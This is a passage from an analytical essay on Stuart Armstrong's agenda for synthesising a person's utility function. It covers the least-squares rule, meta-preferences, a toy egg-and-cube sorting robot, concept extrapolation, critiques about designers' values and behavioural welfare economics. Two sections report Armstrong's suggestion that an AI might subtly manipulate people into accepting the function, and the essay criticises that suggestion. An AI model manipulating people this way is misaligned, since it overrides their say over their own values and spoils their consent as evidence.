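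### Extending the preferences to every outcome

A function could agree with every partial preference a person has and still be useless, because it could assign any numbers to outcomes the person has not considered. Armstrong next groups similar preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft wherever they occur. The extended preference compares every possible world, but only on that criterion. He expects ordinary clustering methods from machine learning to do the grouping, perhaps with help from the person's own concepts. For instance, if someone strongly wants to be free of bias, the learner could use their idea of bias to sort their other preferences.

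Extending preferences in this way exposes the false beliefs behind some of them. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect the relationship to make them happy and respected. The procedure keeps the preferences for happiness and respect, and a machine acting on them would steer the person away from the relationship. The procedure does not remove preferences merely because they are bad, so a selfish or bigoted person will have a selfish or bigoted utility function, unless the bigotry depends on a factual mistake.

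Correcting a person's factual mistake can leave several possible sets of values. *Resolving human values* describes someone who thinks that humans have souls and pigs do not, and therefore that eating pigs is fine but liposuction defiles the human body. If this person stopped believing in souls, they might decide that what matters is a mind that can think and suffer, and give up pork. They might instead conclude that "defilement" is meaningless and accept any alteration to the body. Or they might keep both original views and defend them as natural and traditional. Armstrong wanted the AI to predict which way the person would want to go. But the answer could depend on which argument they heard first, in which case correcting the facts would not yield a unique set of values.

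Armstrong's procedure gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. People's answers to questions about heaven, hell or conscious plants are poor evidence, because a conscious plant, for example, might not be a plant in any sense they are used to. Some predictions about extremes are wrong, as when people imagine that a great success would satisfy them permanently. Armstrong also suggests a small penalty for ambiguous and unfamiliar outcomes, so that a machine would avoid them unless it had a good reason not to. The procedure imposes this caution on everyone, including people who feel completely certain about such cases.

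### The least-squares rule

The extended preferences still conflict. Armstrong thinks this is less serious than it looks, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites and a weighted sum will usually yield a compromise. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

To add the preferences together, the learner needs a common scale. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong argues that the learner should copy how the person trades one preference off against another, including in situations where some of the preferences are more or less satisfied. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's students made this trade-off differently when choosing than when pricing, and a learner cannot copy both.

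Simple addition also has a flaw. Suppose someone has five partial preferences, all of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E. Armstrong's original method added half a point to the better outcome in each pair and subtracted half a point from the worse one. A and B then both score 1, although the person prefers A to B in the only direct comparison. B's score matches A's only because B is compared with more outcomes that are worse than it. If the person also preferred B to a sixth outcome, B would score higher than A.

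In a follow-up post he replaced addition with a least-squares rule. A preference of weight *w* for one outcome over another is treated as a request that their utilities should differ by *w*. Usually no function can grant every request, so the rule selects the utility function *U* that minimises

Σ *w* (*w* − [*U*(better) − *U*(worse)])²,

where the sum runs over all the partial preferences. (If a single preference ranks many outcomes, the rule averages the squares for that preference first.) The weight appears twice because it sets both the size of the gap and the importance of getting the gap right. Armstrong thinks the two usually go together in people, though someone can be quite certain of a very slight preference.

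With A over B, B over C and A over C, all of weight 1, let *x* be the gap between A and B and *y* the gap between B and C. The rule minimises

(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)² + (1 − *x* − *y*)².

The minimum is at *x* = *y* = 2/3, so A leads C by 4/3. This is a compromise between the lead of 2 implied by the two shorter comparisons and the lead of 1 implied by the direct comparison. The person has compared D and E only with B, so each ends up exactly 1 below B.

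If a chain of comparisons connects all the outcomes, the rule gives exactly one utility function, up to an additive constant. As with reward models, this is true no matter how incoherent the preferences are.

When no chain of preferences connects two groups of outcomes, the preferences do not determine how the groups compare. Armstrong's convention is to give every group the same average utility. A reader of an earlier version of the rule, which had the same effect, pointed out a serious problem with this. Someone might prefer more social connection once everyone has food and shelter, and might also prefer to be in a country with a good safety net if they were living in extreme poverty. If the learner has only these two preferences, it will treat the comfortable worlds and the poor ones as equally good on average.

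The convention also makes the result unstable. Suppose someone prefers walking in the woods to walking along a road, and jazz to opera, both with weight 1, and has never compared walks with music. The woods and jazz then tie. Now suppose they reveal a slight preference, of weight 0.01, for the road over jazz. Nothing conflicts with it, so the rule can satisfy all three preferences exactly, and the woods lead jazz by 1 + 0.01, or 1.01. If the weight were 0.0001, the woods would still lead by 1.0001. An arbitrarily small change in the evidence therefore moves the answer by a full point, which violates Hadamard's third condition. The slight preference could easily be noise, like the scores that raters gave to a chatbot's reply to "Hello".

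### Preferences about preferences

People also have meta-preferences, such as wanting to be more generous or less biased. Armstrong's procedure uses these to raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences. A meta-preference does not take priority merely because it is more abstract, so a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person.

Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, for example. The procedure can first combine all such wishes in the standard way, then use the result to change how it combines everything else. *Toy model #6* also places rationality at this level, as one way of resolving contradictions between lower-level preferences. It notes that people do not always change their minds when they cannot find the flaw in an argument, and that we would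 not always want them to.

To prevent loops, Armstrong orders the meta-preferences so that each can affect only those below it. Otherwise "I want a simple moral system" could keep reinforcing itself, because it is simple, and "I want my values to be complex" could undermine itself for the same reason. People's meta-preferences can also give simple preferences extra weight, but they can't require the final utility function to be simple, because its simplicity can't be judged until the procedure has produced it.

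Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself, separately from preferences about the world, such as wanting somebody to understand them. He regards identity preferences as more fragile. By default, the procedure adds up preferences about the world but combines identity preferences with a "smoothmin", a smoothed version of the minimum that depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. Suppose a person wants to be both a good scientist and a loyal friend. One life scores 10 for science and 0 for friendship, and another scores 4 for each. Addition favours the first life by 10 to 8, but the minimum favours the second by 4 to 0. Someone whose trade-offs differ can in principle override the default.

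The last step is to check the finished function. Strong general preferences should already have excluded most disasters, since a person who wants to be free of pain presumably also strongly prefers not to kill everyone. But Armstrong thinks some requirements are hard to express as partial preferences, especially those people only half understand, such as the hope that no world could be terrible in a way that nobody could describe. He would keep a short list of these and test the function against them. The procedure's designers have such requirements too, and he warns them to notice when theirs override the subject's.

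### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

Later in 2019, Armstrong worked through the procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot stands in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt, which carries blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") past it and out of the room. The robot is supposed to put each object in the right bin. It has been sloppily trained, so its preferences do not quite fit together:

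| Partial preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | None |
| Each position on the belt over the next one to the right | 1 | 1 |

For rubes, the second and third rows imply that the right bin is 24 better than the wrong one, but the robot's direct comparison makes it only 20 better. If the floor counts as 0, the least-squares rule gives the right bin a utility of 10.46 and the wrong bin −10.46. For bleggs, it gives 8.60 and −8.60.

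The belt produces stranger results. Common sense suggests that a blegg on the four positions of the belt should score 0, −1, −2 and −3, and that losing it off the end should score −4. The rule instead gives 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so a blegg scores higher at the start of the belt than on the floor, although the robot never expressed that preference. This happens because no preference connects the floor and the belt for bleggs, so the convention sets the average of each group to 0. Armstrong points out this oddity himself.

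The robot's meta-preferences then adjust these utilities. One, with a weight of 2, is that only the bins should matter. It reduces the weights of the two belt preferences, which are 2 and 1, to zero, and this removes the odd values. Another, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should care about rubes and bleggs in the same way. It moves every weight one point towards its counterpart, which brings the utilities of the correct bins to about 9.8 for rubes and 9.2 for bleggs. These two utilities would be equal if this meta-preference had a weight of 1.5.

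The robot gives slightly different answers when a question is rephrased, so Armstrong also lets it want uncertain preferences to count for less. Subtracting each weight's standard deviation lowers the two utilities to 9.00 and 8.40. The final function moves closer to these figures the stronger this wish is relative to the default method's weight, which does not come from any of the robot's preferences.

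The problem of timing also arises with identity preferences. When a second robot joins the first, the first robot says before the sorting starts that it does not mind which of them does it. If asked again halfway through, it cares mainly about its own score until it has caught up with the other robot. A meta-preference for its expected later view would settle the matter, even if the robot wrongly believed that its view would not change. If the robot has no such meta-preference, the procedure needs a default.

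Finally, unrecognisable objects start arriving, some alive and some glowing, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot that cares only about the bins has no reason to press it, because it can ignore the objects. A cautious robot that still had the belt preferences might press it, in case some of the objects counted as rubes that it was about to lose. The meta-preference that removed the ugly belt values also removed the robot's reason for caution.

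Armstrong could not find a real machine-learning system that was transparent enough, so he invented the robot and its weights. He also assumed that machine learning would identify which of the robot's preferences were noise, such as tiny preferences for one floor tile over another. The example shows that somebody who has the partial preferences can carry out the later steps, but it does not test whether anyone could extract those preferences from a brain.

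### Why build a utility function at all

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He still wants to construct one because he expects it to be stable. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose value for nothing, as the victim of a money pump does, so an agent able to modify itself has a reason to become consistent. He thinks people will face the same pressure as they gain control over their own minds. If their preferences are going to become consistent anyway, he would rather choose a good utility function now than let them drift to an arbitrary one. A utility function is also easier to transfer between agents or situations than other kinds of goal.

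These reasons concern what a powerful agent should have, and they would apply equally to a function unrelated to the person. One reader, otherwise impressed by the agenda, agreed that some formal synthesis was needed but remained unconvinced that it should produce a utility function.

Armstrong describes the utility function as constructed, not discovered in the person, and calls it "adequate, rather than elegant". In *Resolving human values*, adequacy means that the result is not disastrous by the person's current values, and that any strong value strongly influences it unless the person's other values firmly oppose that value. An elegant theory, such as the view that only pleasure matters, becomes complete by ignoring most of what people care about.

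Armstrong acknowledges that the synthesis could be done in many ways, but hopes the differences won't matter much because every reasonable version will avoid disaster. In Hadamard's terms, he makes sure that an answer exists but gives up on its being unique, so he needs all the possible answers to be safe to maximise.

Armstrong makes a similar argument about approximation. A real machine could only estimate the ideal function, and its estimate might be far off by any formal measure. But people can see that ending all meaningful human contact because relationships are sometimes painful would violate most people's preferences, so a very intelligent machine trying to approximate the ideal function should recognise this too. The argument is plausible for such gross errors, provided that someone has already defined the ideal well enough for the machine to aim at it. It is weaker where people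 would not recognise the mistake themselves, and an ambitious learner has to act without their help in those situations.

### Armstrong's odds and the gaps he admits

When Armstrong published the agenda, he gave it a 10% chance, or a little more, of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large ones in the concept. He added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make major progress on AI in a summer, could have said the same about their own plans.

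One gap Armstrong admits is in handling preferences that refer to themselves. The most troublesome is an ordinary reaction that *Resolving human values* labels "You're not the boss of me!" If a machine tells people what they really want, many will disagree on principle, whatever it says. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more willing to accept the result. He also suggests that, if the function were known to be safe, the machine might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less and rebel more. Manipulation would also make their later agreement worthless as evidence that the function was right.

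The procedure also fails to capture moral growth. Many people expect and want their values to change, but a function built from a single moment stays fixed. The function can allow for apparent moral learning that is really factual learning, as when someone would become an anarchist if anarchism turned out to make people flourish. Programming a person's values to become steadily less selfish seems to Armstrong like a cheat, since the destination is known in advance. Predicting the change does not solve the problem either. If a person is equally likely to end up caring a great deal about something or not at all, the machine may average the two outcomes and act on values the person will never hold.

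Lengthening the moment helps only partly. Armstrong notes that it reduces the excessive influence of passing urges but leaves more room for drift and manipulation.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the underdefined part is really hard to deal with. For example, a dubious politician might win an election and start to behave like an authoritarian. People think they should resist tyranny but put up with a disappointing election result until the next vote. This case has features of both, so they may have no existing preference about it.

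The sorting robot has the same difficulty when purple cubes and purple eggs appear on the belt. It could ignore them, since they are neither rubes nor bleggs. It could treat a purple cube as partly a rube and give it part of the reward. Or it could put the purple objects in the two spare bins. All three policies handle red cubes and blue eggs the same way, so the robot's existing preferences about those objects don't favour any one policy.

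Armstrong later made this problem the centre of his work, called it concept extrapolation, and pursued it at Aligned AI, a company he founded with Rebecca Gorman. Concept extrapolation means taking a concept or goal defined in familiar situations and extending it safely to unfamiliar ones, where features that used to occur together no longer do. A machine should detect when its old concept could be extended in more than one way and work out the main options. It can then have a person choose between them, or act cautiously enough that its behaviour is acceptable under all of them.

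Extending the machine's goals only when a new case arises is a more modest task than writing down a complete utility function in advance. But a person who has never thought about purple cubes may form a preference only when asked, and the wording of the question could then determine which extension the machine adopts.

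## Whether Armstrong's procedure puts in the designer's own values

Armstrong acknowledges that his procedure constructs a person's utility function instead of discovering one. Critics suspect that many of the values that go into it are the designer's. If so, a machine maximising the function would partly be serving the designer while supposedly serving the person.

This objection covers three complaints. The designer's choices may be arbitrary, meaning that other choices would have been just as reasonable but produced a different function. They may be hidden, so that people mistake the result for a measurement of what they want. Or the designer may have no authority to make them, however sensible and open they are, because the values belong to someone else. Publishing every choice would end the concealment but leave the choices just as arbitrary. Showing that the choices make little practical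 difference would address the arbitrariness and make the lack of authority matter less.

### Where the choices enter

Armstrong's agenda describes the method as based on "a small number of arbitrary choices". These are the main ones, with alternatives that another designer might prefer:

| Decision | Armstrong's choice | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a preference | Comparisons inside the person's mental models | What the person does, or what they say after long thought |
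| Time window | One moment, or a short period around it | Several years |
| Permitted questions | Short ones that barely disturb the person | Long ones that set out the arguments |
| Extreme situations | Preferences about them count for less | They count in full if the person is sure of them |
| Common scale | The best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome 0 | The best scores 1 and the worst 0 |
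| Combining preferences | Addition for preferences about the world, a smoothed minimum for those about identity | The same method for both |
| Meta-preferences | Each one affects only those below it | They can all affect one another |
| Preferences that reject the method | The method combines them like any others | They are exempt |

The common scale can determine what a machine does. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had failed to find an intrinsically good way to set the scale, and that several ways seemed acceptable. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats. One has a garden, and the other two are close to work. The person wants a garden with strength 1 and a short commute with strength 0.8. If each preference is scaled from 0 for the worst flat to 1 for the best, the garden flat scores 1 and the others score 0.8.

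On Armstrong's scale, where the average flat scores 0, a flat without a garden scores −0.5 for that preference. The garden flat scores −2 for the commute, because it is far from work and the other two flats are close. Its total is now 1 − 1.6, or −0.6, while the others each get −0.5 + 0.8, or 0.3. If one of the flats near work comes off the market, the average changes and the garden flat wins again. We can count the flats, but to average over all possible worlds, someone has to decide how many worlds of each kind to include.

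Armstrong would rather copy the person's own trade-offs where the learner can find them, and he tries to limit how many distinctions the procedure imposes. The procedure treats preferences about the world differently from preferences about identity because he thinks it is crucial to get that distinction right, even for people who do not draw it sharply themselves. It does not separate moral preferences from other kinds, or selfish ones from altruistic ones. Someone who thinks duty should override pleasure therefore gets that result only if their own meta-preferences are strong enough to produce it.

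### The same answers with a different winner

Armstrong's least-squares rule looks for utilities whose gaps match the strengths of the person's preferences as closely as possible. Suppose someone prefers A to B with weight 3, B to C with weight 2, and C to A with weight 1. Let *x* be A's lead over B, and *y* be B's lead over C. The rule minimises

3(3 − *x*)² + 2(2 − *y*)² + (1 + *x* + *y*)².

The minimum is at *x* = 21/11 and *y* = 4/11, so A comes first, 1.91 ahead of B, and B is 0.36 ahead of C.

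Now suppose that the person's answers about A and B varied with the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation of 2, while their other answers never varied. In the example of the robot that sorts eggs and cubes, Armstrong suggested subtracting each weight's standard deviation before combining the preferences. The weights become 1, 2 and 1, and the rule minimises

(1 − *x*)² + 2(2 − *y*)² + (1 + *x* + *y*)².

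The minimum is now at *x* = −0.6 and *y* = 1.2. B comes first, then A, then C, although the person has given exactly the same answers. Other ways of treating those answers give other results:

| Treatment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's rule | 1.39 | −0.52 | −0.88 |
| The same, but every squared error counts equally | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Armstrong's rule, after subtracting half of each standard deviation | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
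| Armstrong's rule, after subtracting all of each standard deviation | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Armstrong's rule, with the preference for C over A counted twice | 0.92 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

None of these treatments is silly. Even the last could easily happen if the person expressed the same preference in two ways and the learner failed to group the two expressions together. B and C tie if every squared error counts equally. *Toy model piece #5*, the post that introduced the rule, instead counts each squared error in proportion to its weight.

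The rule can also overturn a consistent ranking. Suppose someone prefers A to B and A to C, both with weight 1, and B to C with weight 5. The order is A, B, C, but the strengths are inconsistent, since A should be further ahead of C than B is. The rule puts B first, 1.27 ahead of A. A designer who cared more about respecting the order of people's preferences than about matching their strengths would reject this rule. The designer has to judge which matters more, because people's answers do not determine it.

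A commenter on the same post asked why groups of outcomes should have the same average utility when no chain of preferences connects them. Armstrong replied that we have no information to distinguish them. But having no reason to rank one group above another doesn't justify ranking them equally, and a machine that maximises the utility function will treat them as equal.

### A film ranking that could have come out differently

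In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) tried something like the procedure on himself by ranking ten Star Wars films. He put *The Empire Strikes Back* first and *The Phantom Menace* last, far behind the rest. He says that this ranking did not exist until he made it, and that on another day or in another mood he would have produced a substantially different one.

He started with a few comparisons that were clear to him and then compared other films on whatever criteria seemed relevant. *Rogue One* could have gone in many places, lower if he had emphasised emotional arcs and higher if he had emphasised an exciting story or the toll of war. He then compared more pairs to remove circular preferences. He had hoped to put *Revenge of the Sith* higher, to show that it was a decent film, but it lost every comparison with the films outside its trilogy. Knowing that he would publish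 the list also influenced him. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker*, but did not feel he could justify putting it above *A New Hope*.

Armstrong had the authority to rank films on his own behalf, and he hid nothing, yet the result was still partly arbitrary. The example also gives some support to his claim that the arbitrariness need not matter much. He was sure throughout that *The Empire Strikes Back* was good and *The Phantom Menace* was terrible, so any sensible method would probably have kept them near the top and bottom. A machine choosing a film for him would have done well with any of these rankings. Choosing between careers as a nurse and a violinist is harder, because neither option is better in nearly every respect.

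Armstrong expects an AI to do this more systematically than he did, by asking about more comparisons and allowing for different moods. He was less confident about the three meta-preferences he had noticed in himself. He wanted to avoid circular preferences and, partly subconsciously, to use criteria he could defend. He also wanted to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not bad, but that looked like an ordinary preference. He wrote that if he cannot tell which of his own preferences are meta-preferences, that part of the agenda needs improving.

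In a comment on the post, G Gordon Worley doubted that people's meta-preferences behave systematically. Worley thinks preferences exist only at the moment of decision, and may show statistical regularities without having the mathematical structure that Armstrong seems to need. If Worley is right, the procedure would have to impose much of that structure, and the instructions it attributes to the person for combining their preferences would be partly the designer's work.

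### Letting the person choose the rule

Armstrong's main answer to the complaint about authority is that the person can override him. He told the Future of Life Institute that many of the procedure's assumptions come from his own outlook, including his worry about oversimplifying values and his rejection of moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. But people's strong meta-preferences will override these defaults, so his judgement matters mainly for people who have no strong view.

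This gives the person considerable influence, but it cannot remove the designer from the process. If a person's meta-preferences conflict, something has to combine them before they can select a rule. Suppose someone holds four views on how to combine their preferences. The first, with weight 4, is that stronger preferences should count for more. The other three, each with weight 1, are separate reasons to count all preferences equally. The first view wins by 4 to 3 if the views are weighted by strength, but loses by 3 to 1 if they count equally. Each rule wins when it is used to combine the views, so requiring the person's rule to pass this test does not decide between them.

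Armstrong's standard method gives more influence to stronger preferences, so it would favour the rule that does the same. He applies this method even to meta-preferences that explicitly reject it, because the procedure has to reach an answer and must not let a preference boost itself through a feedback loop. He would let people's meta-preferences control more of their own synthesis if someone found a method that met both conditions, but someone would still have to choose that method.

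With the circular preferences among A, B and C, the winner can depend on the weight given to the default method. Suppose the person wants uncertain answers to count for less, and this wish has weight 2. In the sorting-robot example, Armstrong mixes the original function with the adjusted one according to the weights of the default method and of the wish to change it. Under the same rule, A still wins with 0.46 to B's 0.23 if the default has weight 1, but B wins with 0.38 to A's 0.28 if it has weight 0.5. The default's weight, which the person never supplied, therefore determines whether their wish changes the winner.

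Appealing to still higher preferences raises the same problem at the next level. In an online discussion of conflicting preferences, one commenter described asking "why" repeatedly and going back dozens of layers, with the causes multiplying and sometimes leading back to each other. Even if a person's reasons came to an end, the procedure would need a rule for what to do with the final ones.

The same difficulty affects alternatives to Armstrong's procedure. Under his post *A theory of human values*, a commenter considered teaching an AI metaphilosophy, or how to do philosophy, so that the AI could improve the procedure itself. The commenter said this seemed more robust, but argued that at some point people must hand control to a framework or way of reflecting that they specified in advance, and did not find it obvious that Armstrong's approach was far from that point. This is a fair defence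 of Armstrong against anyone who promises to avoid such choices altogether, but it does not show that he chose the right point to hand over control.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), the safety researcher Charlie Steiner wrote that people often recommend principles for reasoning about their values that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Extra layers of this reasoning made Steiner trust an AI less. This is a practical reason to give people's meta-preferences less power, even though the complaint about authority is a reason to give them more. But a designer who limits that power to protect people is making another judgement on their behalf.

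### Declared choices and the lack of a neutral method

Armstrong has a good answer to the charge of concealment. He told the Future of Life Institute that any method requires many choices, and that he was writing down as many as he could so that others could see them. Even philosophers have contradictory views about how to resolve contradictions, and the order in which people receive information can change the preferences they learn. He concluded that no single fundamental process would work.

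Ordinary preference learning supports his claim that there is no neutral alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model fitted to people's comparisons ranks options by how often they win, even where a ranking by average utility would be different. A developer who uses such a model has chosen a way to combine conflicting answers, perhaps without knowing it. Armstrong's formula at least lets a critic see the choice and work out how a different one would change the result.

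Some teaching materials encourage this kind of openness. Stanford's course notes *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* discuss a system that learns from academic reviewers and gives more influence to those who have written more reviews. The notes state the value embedded in this option, that past data reflect "true" preferences worth copying, and warn that it would give senior researchers and people at top institutions more influence. That example involves many people's judgements, but a designer could likewise state the value embedded in each choice in Armstrong's procedure.

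Even if designers declare their choices in a technical document, users may still get the wrong impression. In a comment on the agenda, Steiner argued that once designers have specified a procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check itself against. In Steiner's view, humans are clusters of atoms, and preferences appear only when someone models them at a suitable level of detail. Steiner thought the aim had always been to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising the function rather than learning it.

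Steiner then worried that telling people at the start of every explanation that they have no actual preferences would be bad public relations, and suggested that researchers might find jargon that let them say the AI learns people's preferences. Another participant suggested saying that people lack consistent preferences and that the AI will look for a good approximation. This is easier to accept, but it could bring the concealment back. An approximation is normally to something, so a user could reasonably conclude that there is one true function and that the machine has come close to it.

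Steiner liked Armstrong's outline more than most proposals, but raised a different objection in *Some Comments*, that it contained too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition once relied on features that researchers designed by hand, and improved when larger models with more computing power replaced most of them. This is an example of what the AI researcher Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat human ingenuity. Steiner suggested that value learning might also go better with fewer details specified in advance. Designing a dam requires knowing how water and concrete behave, and in Steiner's view researchers do not yet know the equivalent facts about value learning.

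When the Future of Life Institute raised the bitter lesson with Armstrong, he replied that it applies where people can recognise success. Researchers can check whether a program has won a game or labelled a picture correctly, and then adjust the program. With a person's values, they have no known correct answer to check against. His example was how strongly to favour simple functions when fitting the person's preferences. He wants to favour them only weakly, because he fears losing something valuable, and says the data can't settle how strongly to do so. He admitted that this puts in some of his own wisdom, but said the main purpose was to avoid disasters.

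In his reply, Armstrong explains why some guidance has to come from people, but he does not show that his own guidance is right. The fear of losing a value through oversimplification is also a value judgement. Someone else might worry more that the procedure would preserve a person's every prejudice and passing urge.

Larger models would not remove such judgements either, as Steiner acknowledged in the discussion under the same post. Training data do not determine how a system should generalise beyond them, so that has to come from the model and the way people train it. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. It improves image recognition because it favours smooth boundaries between kinds of image, and the real boundaries are usually smooth. An equivalent technique for values would favour some extensions of a person's preferences over others,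 and the person would find it harder to notice than a line in Armstrong's table of defaults.

In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think and want. People do this instinctively but have trouble explaining how, so he expects designers will have to build it into the machine deliberately. The designers' own habits of interpreting other people are therefore part of the procedure from the start.

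The designer's choices matter most where the procedure extends preferences to unfamiliar worlds. Armstrong gave the Institute the example of people bred to be slaves, who strongly want to be slaves but do not particularly enjoy it. Most people's opposition to slavery developed in a world where slavery involved coercion and where people usually enjoy what they want. That opposition could support either respecting the wishes of people bred this way or refusing ever to create them.

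Wei Dai questioned whether machine learning could make such extensions, using the example of valuing conscious experience. Dai suggested instead that people seem to work out what they mean by an idea like "positive conscious experience" by doing philosophy, so researchers who understood that activity better might be able to program or teach it. Armstrong treats the difficulty as one of symbol grounding, but that does not make it purely factual, because a person's use of a concept may never have settled whether it covers the new case.

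One commenter on Steiner's post proposed that the system find every reasonable generalisation, produce cases where these differ, and ask the person about those cases until few possibilities remained. Steiner doubted that people could answer reliably about the far future, because they might not have time to think and because wanting to protect their self-image can lead them to say foolish things about distant situations. Steiner also accepted that people who agree on all everyday cases can reach very different conclusions about trolley problems or utopias. Asking the person about disputed cases leaves the designer with less to decide, but the designer still determines which generalisations count as reasonable.

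### Whether every reasonable version avoids disaster

Armstrong defends the arbitrary choices by arguing that any reasonable version of the process should be good enough. He told the Future of Life Institute that if a small change to it led to disaster, "something has gone wrong with the whole approach".

He illustrated this with two theories of what makes a population's future good. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, while average utilitarians want the most well-being per person. Someone equally drawn to both might as easily report a 45/55 split between them as a 55/45 one. Armstrong accepts that a powerful AI would create very different futures depending on the split it used, and that a future created under one split would rate very badly under another. But he thinks the person should find these futures about equally good, because their own views are less precise than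 these numbers.

A small calculation shows why this could be right. Suppose a crowded future scores 100 on the total view and 0 on the average view, and a small, blissful one scores the reverse. A machine that gives the total view 55% of the weight prefers the crowded future by 55 to 45, while one that gives it 45% prefers the blissful future by the same margin. If the wrong split makes a machine pick the wrong future, the person loses 10 points out of 100, even though the two worlds have almost nothing in common. If some compromise scores 80 on both views, both machines will choose it.

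More generally, if an error in the function never changes any outcome's utility by more than ε, the outcome a machine picks can be at most 2ε worse than the true best, because its choice looks at most ε better than it is and the true best looks at most ε worse. This holds however powerful the machine is. Critics who worry that strong optimisation magnifies small mistakes are right that the resulting worlds can differ greatly, but the loss of value stays small if the error is small for every outcome.

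A small error in a preference's weight may have a large effect on some outcomes. If the preference's score varies by 10 points in ordinary life, a weight that is wrong by 0.01 changes the total by at most 0.1. If a powerful machine can raise that score by a million, the same error changes the total by 10,000 and could outweigh everything else the person cares about. Total well-being is such a score because it can keep growing as the population grows.

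A designer can prevent this by limiting how high each score can go. Armstrong's scale gives the best possible outcome a score of 1, although the worst outcome can still fall far below zero, as the flat with the long commute did. But if 1 stands for the best world that a superintelligent machine could create, the difference between a happy life and a miserable one today may be a tiny fraction of a point. So whether small errors remain harmless depends on the common scale, which Armstrong could not find a principled way to set.

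Reasonable versions of the procedure can also differ by more than a small error in the weights. In the circular example, subtracting the standard deviations makes the machine choose B. According to the original function, choosing B over A loses 84% of the difference between the best option and the worst. That loss hardly matters if A, B and C are three pleasant ways to spend an evening, but it might matter a great deal if they are three futures for everyone the person loves. We can't tell these cases apart from the utilities, which have no natural zero or unit.

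Someone therefore has to judge from outside the function whether an outcome is a disaster. Armstrong accepts this and says "our current preferences" provide a somewhat informal measure of quality. His defence is fairly convincing for mass death or total loneliness, where almost everyone would agree with the designer. It is less convincing for a world that some people would consider a paradise and others a tragedy, such as one where machines satisfy every wish and nobody has to make an effort. A designer who classes that world as an acceptable variation has decided something that the person might regard as central to their values.

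A reader of the agenda also argued that if the procedure that produces the utility function is separate from the AI that maximises it, the AI's intelligence is no reason to trust the procedure. Armstrong replied that he was relying on that intelligence only to approximate the ideal function. When the reader asked how anyone could be confident that the ideal captured what people care about, Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda and said more research was needed.

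### Steering people towards the result

If people examined the finished function and accepted it, their consent would largely answer the complaint about authority, because the designer's choices would matter less. But Armstrong expects people to reject almost any function an AI gives them, and he told the Future of Life Institute that this reaction is a perfectly fine meta-preference. In effect, whichever synthesis process the designer uses, people will believe that a different one would have been better.

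He suggested subtle manipulation as a way to counteract this reaction, which might otherwise make the result unstable.

The reader who warned that manipulation could backfire also asked why the AI should not let people change the function, and suggested that those who kept changing it on a whim might learn that this did them no good. This proposal fits Armstrong's principle of letting strong meta-preferences override his defaults better than manipulation does. Almost everyone wants some say over who defines their values, and manipulation would override that wish because the wish conflicts with the procedure.

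Armstrong did not present manipulation as essential to the method, and he expects people's other preferences to prevent an AI from forcibly rewriting them. But he thinks designers may be unable to avoid overriding people's views about how to combine their preferences, since most people have never thought deeply about the question. Explaining the options first would let people form a view, although that view might depend on the explanation.

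## How welfare economists judge what is better for people whose choices conflict

A designer who combines one person's conflicting preferences faces much the same problem as an official who sets policy for people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. Welfare economists study whether policies make people better off. Traditionally, if someone picks *x* when they could have had *y*, these economists infer that *x* is better for that person. Behavioural welfare economics deals with cases in which the same person's choices conflict.

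### One pension plan with two defaults

In the standard example, from *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a pension plan funded from their wages. Until 1998, new employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled them automatically and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund unless they chose otherwise. Employees had the same options under both systems. Of those hired in the year before the change, 49% joined, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after, although the earlier group had had longer to join.

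Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

About 37% of employees therefore seem to accept whichever default they are given. If the 49% enrolment rate under the old system reflects what employees want, automatic enrolment puts more than a third of them into a plan they would rather not join. If the 86% rate under automatic enrolment does, the old system kept those same people out of a plan they wanted. The company has to pick a default, but the enrolment records are consistent with both interpretations.

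### Removing the mistake

Many behavioural economists would try to work out what the employees would have chosen if they had not made a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. The economist models the mistake, removes its effect, and treats what remains as the person's true preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

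Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned this idea into a calculation. They consider a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model that describes how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more heavily they weigh losses than gains. The doctor then resets both to the values expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment.

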